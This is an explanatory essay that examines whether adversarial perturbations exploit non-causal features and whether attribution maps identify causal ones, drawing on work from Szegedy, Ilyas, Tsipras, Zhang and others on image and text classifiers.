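# Whether adversarial examples exploit non-causal features and explanations track causal ones

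## What the two claims say and what "causal" means in each

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a trained model mislabels it, although people would still give it the original label. Most research concerns image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows. The alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, is usually too faint to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but a classifier still got about half of them right. Perturbations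 computed against a particular classifier, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Researchers dispute why such small perturbations are enough to change a model's prediction, and some explanations appeal to causation. On this view, perturbations exploit features that statistically predict the label but have no causal connection to it. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) attribute the vulnerability to models' focus on spurious correlations between the label and an image's "style", meaning the factors that affect the image but not its content. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) suggests backgrounds, colours and camera angles as possible sources of the vulnerability.

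The other claim is that explanation methods, which mark the parts of an input that led to a model's decision, pick out the causal features. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), for example, treats two large families of these methods as based on one principle, whether a feature is a "cause" of the model's prediction.

"Causal" usually means something different in the claim about attacks than in the claim about explanations. Together, the claims therefore don't establish that a model's features divide into causal ones, which explanations reveal, and non-causal ones, which attacks exploit, although they suggest it.

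### Perturbations, features and scores

A classifier's loss is a number that measures how badly its output fits the correct label. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. An attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture to raise it. The usual procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as a repeated step:

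x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

Here x(t) is the picture after t steps, y its correct label and L the loss. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a small amount α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings any pixel that differs from its original value by more than a fixed limit ε back within that limit. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) gives 4/255 as a common choice of ε for images, equal to four steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and reached nearly the same loss each time. They took this to suggest that other gradient-based attacks would do little better.

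The same paper reports results for adversarially trained models, which learn from PGD-perturbed inputs instead of the clean inputs used to train standard models. They resist attacks better than standard models do, but far from perfectly. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, the best one kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks tested.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as the brightness of one pixel or a score for how furry an animal looks. A feature is predictive (the paper's word is "useful") if it correlates with the correct label across the data. With labels of +1 and −1, and the feature scaled to average zero, this means that label times feature is positive on average. The definition does not depend on where the correlation comes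 from. A predictive feature is robust if it keeps its correlation under every allowed perturbation, and non-robust otherwise.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations work by changing predictive, non-robust features. This is weaker than the causal claim, because it treats the features as real but brittle regularities in the data and leaves open whether they are causally tied to the label. Other writers have often assumed without comment that they are not. *Natural Jammers* (2026), for example, reports a prevailing view of non-robust features as "spurious shortcuts". The causal claim about attacks therefore requires both that perturbations act through predictive features and that those features are non-causal. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs", and for these the first part of the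 claim would fail.

The claim about explanations mainly concerns attribution maps, which give each input feature a score for its part in one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the inputs. For an image, the scores form a second image, also called a saliency map. One of the simplest methods, input times gradient, multiplies each input's value by the rate at which the output changes with that input.

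### Causal for the output and causal for the label

Calling one thing a cause of another is a claim about what would happen if someone intervened to set the first thing's value and left the other mechanisms alone. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of open umbrellas, which are good evidence of rain even though closing them does not stop it.

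One can intervene on the numbers fed to a classifier and observe how its output changes. In this sense, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output. They add that this tells us nothing about causal relations outside the computer, where the attribute the algorithm predicts may well cause the features. They use separate symbols for a property of an object and the number fed to the algorithm, because one can change the number without changing the object. Even within the algorithm, an input can predict the output without causing it. In their example, two inputs always have the same value and the algorithm returns the first, so the second input predicts the output perfectly even though changing it has no effect.

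Every feature a model uses is a cause of its output, since using a feature means that the output would differ if the feature did. An adversarial perturbation is an intervention on the input that changes the output, so the features it works through are causes of the output. The claim that attacks exploit non-causal features therefore makes sense only if "causal" describes a feature's relation to the label.

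The claim that explanations track causal features can be read in two ways, depending on what makes an explanation correct. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two standards. Under the first, an explanation should mark the features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data. Under the second, it should mark what influenced the model's prediction, even where the model relies on spurious correlations. They adopt the second standard, which defines a faithful explanation, and say most evaluations use it.

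*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) mentions the case of a watermark on an X-ray. If a hospital with unusually sick patients watermarks its films, the watermark predicts disease. If a model uses it, a faithful attribution map must score the watermark highly, even though it has no causal tie to the disease. A map that highlighted only the lungs would please a radiologist but misdescribe the model.

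The ambiguity also affects practical advice. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant whose income is correlated with education, job and industry. A non-causal attribution method may score all of these highly, and the applicant may then consider changing careers when a promotion would be enough. Seeking a promotion is sound advice if income is the input that changes the model's decision. The applicant does not need to know whether income also causes people to repay their loans.

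Feature attributions are not automatically faithful either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that, for a broad class of methods, a positive score does not in general imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the output does not depend on the feature. Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from causal analysis of a feature, because most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and these are causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

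### Why a causal feature need not be a cause of the label

Defining a causal feature as a cause of the label doesn't work for most image tasks, because in those tasks the class causes the image. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) uses the term this way when it contrasts "causal parents of the target", which remain predictive under interventions, with non-causal shortcuts. In *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues describe someone who intends to write the digit 7. The intention causes a hand movement that produces the image, so the class is the cause and the pixels are effects. They call predicting the class from such pixels anticausal prediction.

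A strict "cause of the label" rule would give perverse results here. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2016) sorts the features of a scene into those that cause an object to be present and those that its presence causes. For a car, asphalt is a cause, since without a road there would usually be no car, while the wheels and the car's shadow are effects. A car detector trained only on causes would therefore use the road and ignore the wheels.

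Under a better definition, a feature is causal if a causal mechanism, in either direction, connects it to what the label names, and if that connection survives interventions on everything else. Wheels meet this definition and asphalt does not, because a car towed into a field and photographed at dusk with another camera still has its wheels but is no longer on asphalt. Shadows are an awkward case, since the car does cause its shadow, but only in suitable light. A non-causal or spurious feature predicts the label only through a common cause or through the way someone selected the data.

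"The label" can mean the thing in the world or the tag that somebody wrote down. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the annotation would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a diagnosis made from a biopsy, so in that case the disease causes the picture. But if a doctor judged the lesion "suspicious" by looking at the image, editing it would change the tag, which means the picture causes the tag.

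If "causal" features are those that affect the label a person gives a picture by eye, then it is true almost by definition that adversarial attacks exploit non-causal features, because a change too faint to notice cannot alter that label. The claim is substantive only if it concerns the object in the picture. It then means that the faint patterns an attack changes are not produced by the cat or the car at all.

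### One strong input and a hundred weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, designed a classification task simple enough to work out by hand. In a version with specific numbers, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong input equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. A hundred weak inputs, independent given y, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0.3y and variance 1. A single weak input has the same sign as the label only about 62% of the time.

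The best possible classifier computes the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of +1 divided by the probability of −1, and answers +1 when the result is positive. The strong input contributes its value times ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. A weak input with value x contributes the difference between two squared distances, ((x + 0.3)² − (x − 0.3)²)/2, which comes to 0.6x. Altogether:

log-odds = 2.94 × (strong input) + 0.6 × (sum of the weak inputs)

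The sum of the weak inputs has mean 30y and standard deviation 10. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the weak inputs alone give 99.87% accuracy. The strong input alone gives 95%, and using both gives about 99.95%.

Suppose an attacker moves every input by 0.6 towards the wrong class. For an example with y = +1, the weak inputs now have mean −0.3, exactly as if they came from the other class. The strong input usually falls from 1 to 0.4, which is still on the correct side. Accuracy drops to about 0.2%. The table shows a typical example with y = +1, in which the strong input is 1 and each weak input equals its mean.

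| | Weight | Value | Score (value × weight) | Change in log-odds under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong input | 2.94 | 1 | 2.94 | −1.77 |
| Each weak input | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | −0.36 |
| All 100 weak inputs | | | 18 | −36 |
| Total | | | 20.94 | −37.77 |

About 95% of the change comes through the weak inputs. If an attacker shifted only the strong input by 0.6, accuracy would stay near 99.9%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had described this arithmetic for linear models in general. The shift to each input stays the same size, while the effect on the output grows with the number of inputs. In the paper's test, a linear classifier that told handwritten threes from sevens went from a 1.6% error rate to 99% when each pixel moved by a quarter of its range. A shift of 0.6 is more than half the size of a strong input of ±1, but a smaller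 shift is enough when there are more weak inputs. Ten thousand weak inputs of mean 0.03y are just as accurate together, and a shift of 0.06 reverses them.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this task any classifier with an error rate of δ on clean inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under such an attack, however much data it was trained on. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that ignores the weak inputs is 95% accurate with or without the attacker, and in their analysis adversarial training leads to this kind of classifier. They also note that any classifier trained on a fresh sample would rely on the same weak inputs, so a perturbation made for one would fool the others. This is called transfer, and Szegedy and colleagues had already observed it in real networks.

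The score column is an attribution map, computed as input times gradient. The strong input scores 2.94 and each weak one about 0.18. Scores vary around these values in real draws, but the largest of the hundred weak scores is typically about 1.7, so the strong input almost always scores highest. Together, the weak inputs account for 18 of the 20.94 points, or 86%. Removing the strong input would lower the classifier's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while removing the hundred weak ones would lower it by five points. Each score is correct, and the scores add up exactly to the log-odds. But if the strong input is the shape of an animal's ears, a map that shows only the highest scores will suggest that the model relies on a causal feature, when it relies mainly on the weak inputs the map omits.

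Nothing so far fixes the causal status of the weak inputs. Say that +1 means cat and −1 means dog. The weak inputs might record the texture of the fur, an effect of the animal itself. Or they might be faint traces of the sensor, because the photographer happened to use one camera for all the cats and another for all the dogs. Both stories can produce the same data, down to the last digit, and with them the same weights, the same attribution map and the same successful attack. (The strong input is no safer: it could be the ears or a name card on the cage.)

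The two classifiers perform differently only under intervention. If the photographer starts picking a camera at random, the fur-based classifier stays 99.95% accurate. The camera-based classifier's accuracy falls to about 50%, because it is nearly always right when the camera matches the animal it used to accompany and nearly always wrong when it does not.

Schölkopf and colleagues (2021) illustrate the general point with storks and birth rates. A correlation between the two is consistent with storks bringing babies, babies attracting storks, or economic development driving both, and observational data cannot distinguish these without further assumptions. Some statistical methods recover the direction of causation from two variables by assuming, for instance, a nonlinear effect with added noise, but according to the 2011 paper on cause-effect models, this approach presupposes that the variables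 have no common cause. Recording which camera took each picture would not help either if camera and animal always vary together. Predictive data alone cannot show whether the weak inputs are causal features, but adding a few photographs of cats taken with the dogs' camera could.

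## The causal account of why small perturbations fool classifiers

Predictive data cannot show which features are causal, so a causal account of adversarial examples needs assumptions from outside that data. Zhang and colleagues state theirs as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second. They based the graph on general knowledge of how images are produced, because methods that infer graphs from data struggle with inputs as large as images.

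### Content, style and the perturbation

The graph has these arrows:

C → X ← S, C → Y, (X, Y, θ) → E, (X, E) → X̃

Content C includes every cause of the image X that matters for the task, and it determines the label Y. Style S is all the other causes. The perturbation E depends on the image, the label and the model's parameters θ, because an attacker typically uses all three to compute it. Adding E to X gives the perturbed image X̃.

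Style (S) and content (C) are independent in this graph, so style and the label (Y) are independent too. They become dependent once the picture (X) is given. Suppose a pale species adds 1 to a picture's brightness and a dark species subtracts 1, while sunlight adds 1 and shade subtracts 1. A brightness of 0 then means either a pale animal in the shade or a dark animal in the sun. Someone who also knows the light can name the species, although light on its own carries no information about species. In the graph, conditioning on X opens the path S → X ← C → Y.

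A classifier always works from a given picture, so it can learn this association between style and label. To locate the effect of an attack, Zhang and colleagues write the probability of a label as a sum over styles s, first for natural pictures and then for perturbed ones:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s)

P_θ(Y | X̃) = Σ P_θ(s | X̃) · P_θ(Y | X̃, s)

The first factor in each sum is the probability of a style given the picture, and the second is the probability of the label given both. They argue that an imperceptible perturbation can hardly change the style, so the attack must work through the second factor. They conclude that the vulnerability comes from spurious correlations between labels and style.

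### Problems with the argument

The paper assumes much of this conclusion at the start. Its premise is that natural and adversarial examples differ only in nuisance factors, on the grounds that changing anything relevant would also change people's decisions. But if an attack changes fur texture too fine for anyone to notice, people will give the same label even though the model has lost a causal feature.

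The sum over styles follows from the law of total probability, which holds for any variable, so it does not single out style either. One could write the same sum over contents. The second factor, P(Y | X, s), is also an odd place to look for a spurious correlation, because in this graph it depends on how common each content is and on how content and style together produce a picture, but not on how common each style is. It would stay the same if a photographer moved every animal into the shade. A model that corrects for shade when estimating an animal's colour is using style properly (statisticians call a variable used this way a suppressor).

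An attack changes the second factor because the attacker computes E from the label. This can happen without any style variable, as in the task with one strong input and a hundred weak ones.

The graph also fits badly with the evidence that Zhang and colleagues cite for it. Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers trained on perturbations alone, with seemingly wrong labels, do well on ordinary test images. A perturbation can teach a classifier something useful for ordinary images only if it contains features that correlate with the label by themselves. In this graph, style and label are independent, so no function of style alone can correlate with the label. Either the perturbations contain traces of content, or the graph is missing a link between style and label.

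The paper's experiments test a defence that follows from the account. Its training loss combines the ordinary prediction loss on perturbed images with a term, weighted by λ, for predicting the label from an estimated style. When λ is zero and an optional term for clean images is left out, this is exactly the adversarial training loss that Mądry and colleagues defined. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, adding the style term to adversarial training raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 51.9% to 54.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.6% to 80.4%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, a larger network improved from 49.6% to 51.6%. The gain was greater at the end of training, with 51.8% accuracy with the style term against 46.4% without it, because long adversarial training tends to erode robustness on test images and the term reduced that decline.

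These gains show that the extra term helps, but not that it isolates style. The images have no style labels. The method finds the directions in the network's internal representation that the final layer does not use to predict the label, adds Gaussian noise to them, and treats the result as style. Those directions may have little to do with lighting or texture.

Earlier research found that adversarial training can make models less robust when spurious correlations change between training and use. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) confirms this but finds exceptions when the training perturbations are small. If adversarial training worked by removing spurious correlations, it should help with these shifts.

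### A common cause in text

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, propose a different graph for text. A variable N, such as the writer's style, affects both the text X and the label Y, which gives the path X ← N → Y. In their example, professional film reviewers tend to use more jargon and judge more harshly. Jargon therefore predicts a negative review, and an attacker can exploit this by swapping jargon into a positive one.

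Here the non-causal feature, a count of jargon words, predicts the label without any conditioning, and the correlation comes only from a common cause. If such a common cause exists, this graph therefore allows the predictive, non-robust features that the image graph rules out. The reviewer is an easily identified common cause for jargon, but someone would have to find one for the faint pixel patterns in attacks on images.

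The proposed remedy is to predict from the effect of the text alone, using a standard formula called backdoor adjustment:

p(y | do(x)) = ∫ p(y | x, n) p(n) dn

Ordinary prediction weights each kind of writer n by p(n | x), the probability that such a writer produced the text x. The adjusted version uses p(n), the share of such writers in general. Suppose that a tenth of reviewers are professionals and that, for reviews with a given content, professionals give a negative verdict 80% of the time and amateurs 40%. If heavy jargon makes it 90% likely that a professional wrote the review, the ordinary prediction is a 76% chance of a negative verdict. The adjusted prediction is 44%, and adding jargon does not change it. The formula treats the text as a cause of the label, which fits a label assigned by a reader but not the reviewer's own rating, since editing the text would not change that rating.

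To apply the formula, Zhao and colleagues use randomised smoothing, a method that adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and averages the classifier's answers. They add the noise to an internal representation of the text and let it stand for N. The averaged answer provably cannot change while a perturbation moves the representation by less than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where σ is the size of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities of the top two classes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 1.28σ. On film reviews from IMDB, the method guaranteed correct answers under every allowed word substitution for 76.5% of reviews, 7.2 percentage points more than the next best method. The guarantee is geometric, though. It holds for any underlying classifier, including one that relies entirely on jargon, so it is no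 evidence that the noise has removed a common cause.

### Inferring causes from effects

A second causal argument concerns the direction of prediction and does not involve style variables. In *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018), Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf start from the principle that a causal mechanism does not depend on how often its inputs occur. Someone who intends to write a 7 draws it the same way whether sevens are common or rare. But when a classifier infers the digit from the ink, the chance that an ambiguous squiggle is a 7 rather than a 1 depends on how common each digit is.

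Inverting a well-behaved mechanism can also be unstable. Suppose two causes a and b produce two readings, a + b and a + 1.01b. Small changes in the causes make small changes in the readings, but an error of 0.01 in the second reading changes the inferred value of b by 1. Kilbertus and colleagues regard adversarial examples as failures of this kind and expect them from a network that maps effects directly to causes. They concede that some inverses are stable and that a coarse property of the cause, such as which digit someone meant, can be much easier to recover than the full cause. Image classifiers need only the coarse property, so the fact that inversion can be unstable does not show that classification must be.

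They propose instead to search for a cause and check it against the mechanism. In their notation, X is the cause and Y the effect, so an image is Y, the reverse of the usage above. Proposition 1 assumes unlimited access to a deterministic causal model f that maps a finite set of causes to effects. For any effect y, one can then try every x to determine whether y has a valid cause and, if so, find an x with f(x) = y. As a corollary, they state that a classifier built this way "cannot be fooled". To classify a photograph of a cat, it would render every object in a library from every angle until one rendering reproduced the photograph, then return that object's name. An ordinary feed-forward network cannot carry out such a search because it performs a fixed number of steps for each input.

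The assumptions are very strong. Someone must already know the true mechanism, and the renderer must have no flaws that an attacker could exploit. The search can also return any object that could have produced the picture, so two objects with different names must never produce the same picture. A cat and a good photograph of a cat would break that condition.

The corollary is also weaker than it seems. It requires an exact match, and a photograph with an adversarial perturbation probably matches no rendering. The classifier then gives no answer, which Kilbertus and colleagues count as correct even though people would still call the picture a cat. Ordinary camera noise would have the same effect unless the model included it among the causes. A practical version must accept the closest match, which Proposition 1 does not cover.

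Schölkopf has since proposed a related hypothesis that adversarial examples should be harder to find for a predictor that infers effects from causes, if it approximates the true mechanism well. This is difficult to test on image benchmarks. Annotators labelled the CIFAR-10 photographs by eye, so predicting the labels from the images already means inferring effects from causes. Yet standard models trained on CIFAR-10 are easy to attack. A poor approximation of the annotators' judgement could explain this vulnerability, but then the causal direction would explain little.

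### Tests of classifiers that model how images arise

Generative classifiers are the closest practical methods to the search. They learn p(image | class), the probability of an image given each class, and apply Bayes' rule to choose the class that best accounts for the image. A standard classifier instead learns the probability of a class given an image.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) built a classifier for handwritten digits and described their aim as a causal model of the inputs. They trained ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. Each contains a network that turns a short code into an image of its digit. To classify an image, the system searches each network for the code whose output is closest to that image, starting from the best of 8,000 random codes and refining it in 50 gradient steps. It then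 chooses the digit with the best score, which rewards closeness and penalises unusual codes. Each autoencoder also has an encoder that could guess the code directly, but they used it only in training because an attacker could fool it.

They compared this method, analysis by synthesis, with other classifiers under many attacks. The table gives the share of test images that each classifier still labelled correctly under the strongest combination of attacks. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

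| Classifier | Clean images | Length up to 1.5 | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Standard network, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

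The adversarially trained network was robust only to the kind of perturbation used in its training, and rounding pixel values gives much of the same protection. The network also labelled noise-like images as digits with over 90% confidence, while the analysis-by-synthesis model did not. Schott and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had not made the network learn more causal features of digits. The smallest perturbations that fooled the analysis-by-synthesis model often produced images that people saw as halfway between two digits, so the attacker had to alter visible strokes.

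Geometry accounts for much of this robustness. A perturbation of length ε can move an image at most ε further from the best match in its own class and at most ε closer to the best match in another. Without the penalty on codes, the decision therefore cannot change until ε exceeds half the difference between the two distances. With the penalty, Schott and colleagues calculated the length below which no perturbation can change the decision. It averaged 0.69, while the median successful attack had a length of 2.3. The same geometry explains the 8% in the table. A digit has 784 pixels, and changing each by 0.3 gives a perturbation of length 8.4, far more than the attacker needs.

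Modelling how images arise from classes does not by itself protect a classifier. The best classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' task compares the exact probability of the inputs under each class, and the attack still defeats it. Generative modelling does not remove spurious features either. If all the cat pictures came from one camera, an accurate model of them will also reproduce that camera's traces.

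Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, try to separate the influences on an image. In their graph the image has three causes: the label Y, factors M that someone can manipulate, such as the position of a digit, and remaining factors Z, such as handwriting. They define a valid attack as an intervention on M. Their classifier, deep CAMA, has a separate network for each cause and can adapt the parts that concern M to manipulated images without labels.

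Deep CAMA did well against the manipulations it was designed for. Training a standard network on vertically shifted digits made it worse on horizontally shifted ones, whereas deep CAMA adapted to one kind of shift without losing accuracy on the other. It could adapt using 1% of the shifted test images, without labels. In synthetic data with a known causal graph, robustness declined as Zhang, Zhang and Li assigned more variables to the wrong places, which is direct evidence that the causal structure mattered there.

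The evidence on adversarial perturbations is harder to interpret. Deep CAMA resisted PGD and a one-step gradient attack on digits better than a standard network, and adaptation added another 20 to 40 percentage points. But it adapted on the full set of attacked test images before classifying them, an advantage the standard network did not have. Gradient attacks also fall outside the theory, because they depend on the label and the model being attacked, while the variable M in Deep CAMA's causal model depends on neither. The paper acknowledges that its design excludes such attacks.

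Both classifiers performed poorly on photographs. A preliminary version of analysis by synthesis was only 54% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. Zhang, Zhang and Li put the accuracy of classifiers of this type below 50%, so they tested deep CAMA only on distinguishing aeroplanes from frogs. It was 88.85% accurate on clean images, compared with 95.60% for a standard network.

### How generative classifiers have fared since

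Some early robustness results did not hold under stronger attacks. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) reported that generative classifiers based on variational autoencoders were more robust than standard ones. It linked this to the conjecture that adversarial examples lie away from the region that natural images occupy, so a generative model should assign them low probability. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) later presented attacks designed for that classifier, which reduced its accuracy to below 5% on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The paper left open whether similar attacks would work on the model of Schott and colleagues, who had warned that its lack of usable gradients might give it an unfair advantage.

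Mackowiak and colleagues (2020) tested generative classifiers in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*. Attackers needed larger perturbations to fool these classifiers, but the fooled classifiers were more confident in the wrong answer.

Diffusion models have since made the approach competitive on photographs. These models learn to remove noise from images, and they can classify an image by finding the class label that leads to the most accurate noise removal. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) reached 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with ε = 8/255, 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained model they compared. They also prove that an ideal diffusion model, one that fits the training and test images perfectly, yields a classifier that in effect assigns an image to the class whose real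 examples lie closest. They argue that this classifier would be completely robust to the usual attacks. As with analysis by synthesis, the protection comes from distance to real examples, and the proof does not use which features are causal. Real diffusion models estimate probabilities less accurately, so the method moves each image towards a more probable one before classifying it.

Tests under changed conditions provide more direct evidence about causal features, because such changes break spurious correlations. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers have significant advantages on realistic benchmarks of this kind. But Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, did not find the same robustness in a classifier that generates images from coarse to fine instead of by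 removing noise. Like diffusion classifiers, it models images given their classes, so the advantage may come more from diffusion than from modeling images this way.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. A generative classifier has to evaluate the image under every class, and a diffusion model needs dozens to hundreds of evaluations for each reliable estimate. On 100 classes of photographs, the coarse-to-fine classifier came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy with 1/89 of the computation. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, still rely on adversarial training. The paper's method uses diffusion models only during training, to supply extra images and internal representations for the classifier to match.

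## Classifiers trained only on adversarial perturbations

The causal accounts disagree about which features an attack changes. Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers can learn from perturbations alone, which is evidence about whether those features predict the label at all. The strength of that evidence depends on how they built the training images.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

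Ilyas and colleagues also put a number on how useful a feature f is. With labels y = ±1, and f scaled to have variance one as well as mean zero, the feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it stays γ-useful when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation δ to each input:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

The usefulness of a useful, non-robust feature is clearly above zero, but an attacker can make the quantity in the second formula negative, so that the feature points, on average, to the wrong class.

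In the task with one strong input and a hundred weak ones, the strong input has a usefulness of 0.90 after scaling, and the sum of the weak inputs has a usefulness of 0.95. When an attacker shifts every input by 0.6, the strong input's usefulness falls to 0.30 and the sum's falls to −0.95. Ordinary training takes into account only usefulness without an attacker, so it does not penalize a classifier for relying on the sum.

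### How the datasets work

To build their datasets, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard model on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class t and ran 100 steps of PGD, this time to lower the model's loss on t instead of raising its loss on the correct label. They then labelled the perturbed image t. Each perturbation had a length of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, that would change each value by about two of 256 brightness levels. For example, an image that still looks like a frog to people might be labelled "horse" and have a perturbation that makes the model classify it as a horse.

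The two training sets differ in how the target class is chosen. In the random-target set, every class is equally likely, so the object in the image carries no information about the new label. In the shifted-target set, the target is always the class after the original one in the list, so every frog is labeled "horse" and every horse is labeled "ship".

A new classifier, trained from scratch on one of these sets, then labeled unmodified test images. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with shifted ones, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine groups of animals, accuracy was 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

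Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain why model quirks alone could not produce this result. Suppose a model gives a large weight to a pattern that predicts nothing in new images. An attacker can use the pattern to change the model's answer, but a classifier trained on the resulting images would learn to rely on the same pattern and fail on the test set.

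Shared non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, as in the task with a hundred weak inputs. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on a shifted-target set made with one model, a ResNet-50. When trained normally, the architectures that learned most from this set were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures is a small sample, but Engstrom and colleagues add that the same trend holds for perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer, since new classifiers learn almost nothing from them.

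### Why shifted targets are the stronger test

When the target labels are random, a classifier trained on the perturbed images can learn from robust features too. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by only 0.1. Random labelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack restores a small one by shifting the feature towards the assigned label. The feature becomes 1.1 for cats labelled "cat", 0.9 for cats labelled "dog", −0.9 for dogs labelled "cat" and −1.1 for dogs labelled "dog". If "cat" is coded as +1 and "dog" as −1, the label times the feature averages 0.1, which may be enough for a new classifier to learn that high values mean "cat".

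If every cat instead gets the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat", cats score 0.9 and dogs −0.9, and the average is −0.9. A classifier that learns from this feature will label real cats as dogs and real dogs as cats. Shifted targets therefore penalise any reliance on robust features.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect using ten provably robust linear features, one per class, taken from a robust CIFAR-10 model. A linear classifier using only these features reached 23.5% test accuracy after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the shifted-target set. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result; the corresponding CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. The measurement is a lower bound because more complex robust features could also leak. With shifted targets, Goh found no leakage and considered it plausible that non-robust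 features account for most of the accuracy.

A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is consistent with this. They rebuilt both sets using an adversarially trained model, whose predictions rarely change under small perturbations. Classifiers trained on the rebuilt sets reached 25.2% accuracy with random targets and 5.8% with shifted ones. The classifier trained on the rebuilt shifted-target set had learned from the visible animals, since its predictions matched the shifted labels (such as "horse" for a frog) on 65.5% of test images. The classifier trained on the original shifted-target set could have done the same, but its predictions matched the shifted labels on only 16.2% of test images and the true labels on 43.7%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the animals.

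The features these classifiers learn need not be meaningless to people, although Ilyas and colleagues describe them that way. A drawing of a horse too faint to notice over a picture of a frog would be non-robust by their definition. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that perturbations contain features people can identify, and offers this as a partial explanation of why classifiers can learn from them.

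### Features contaminated by noise

Goh also found a problem with the definition itself. For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, splits the robust usefulness into two parts:

robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖* / ‖a‖_Σ

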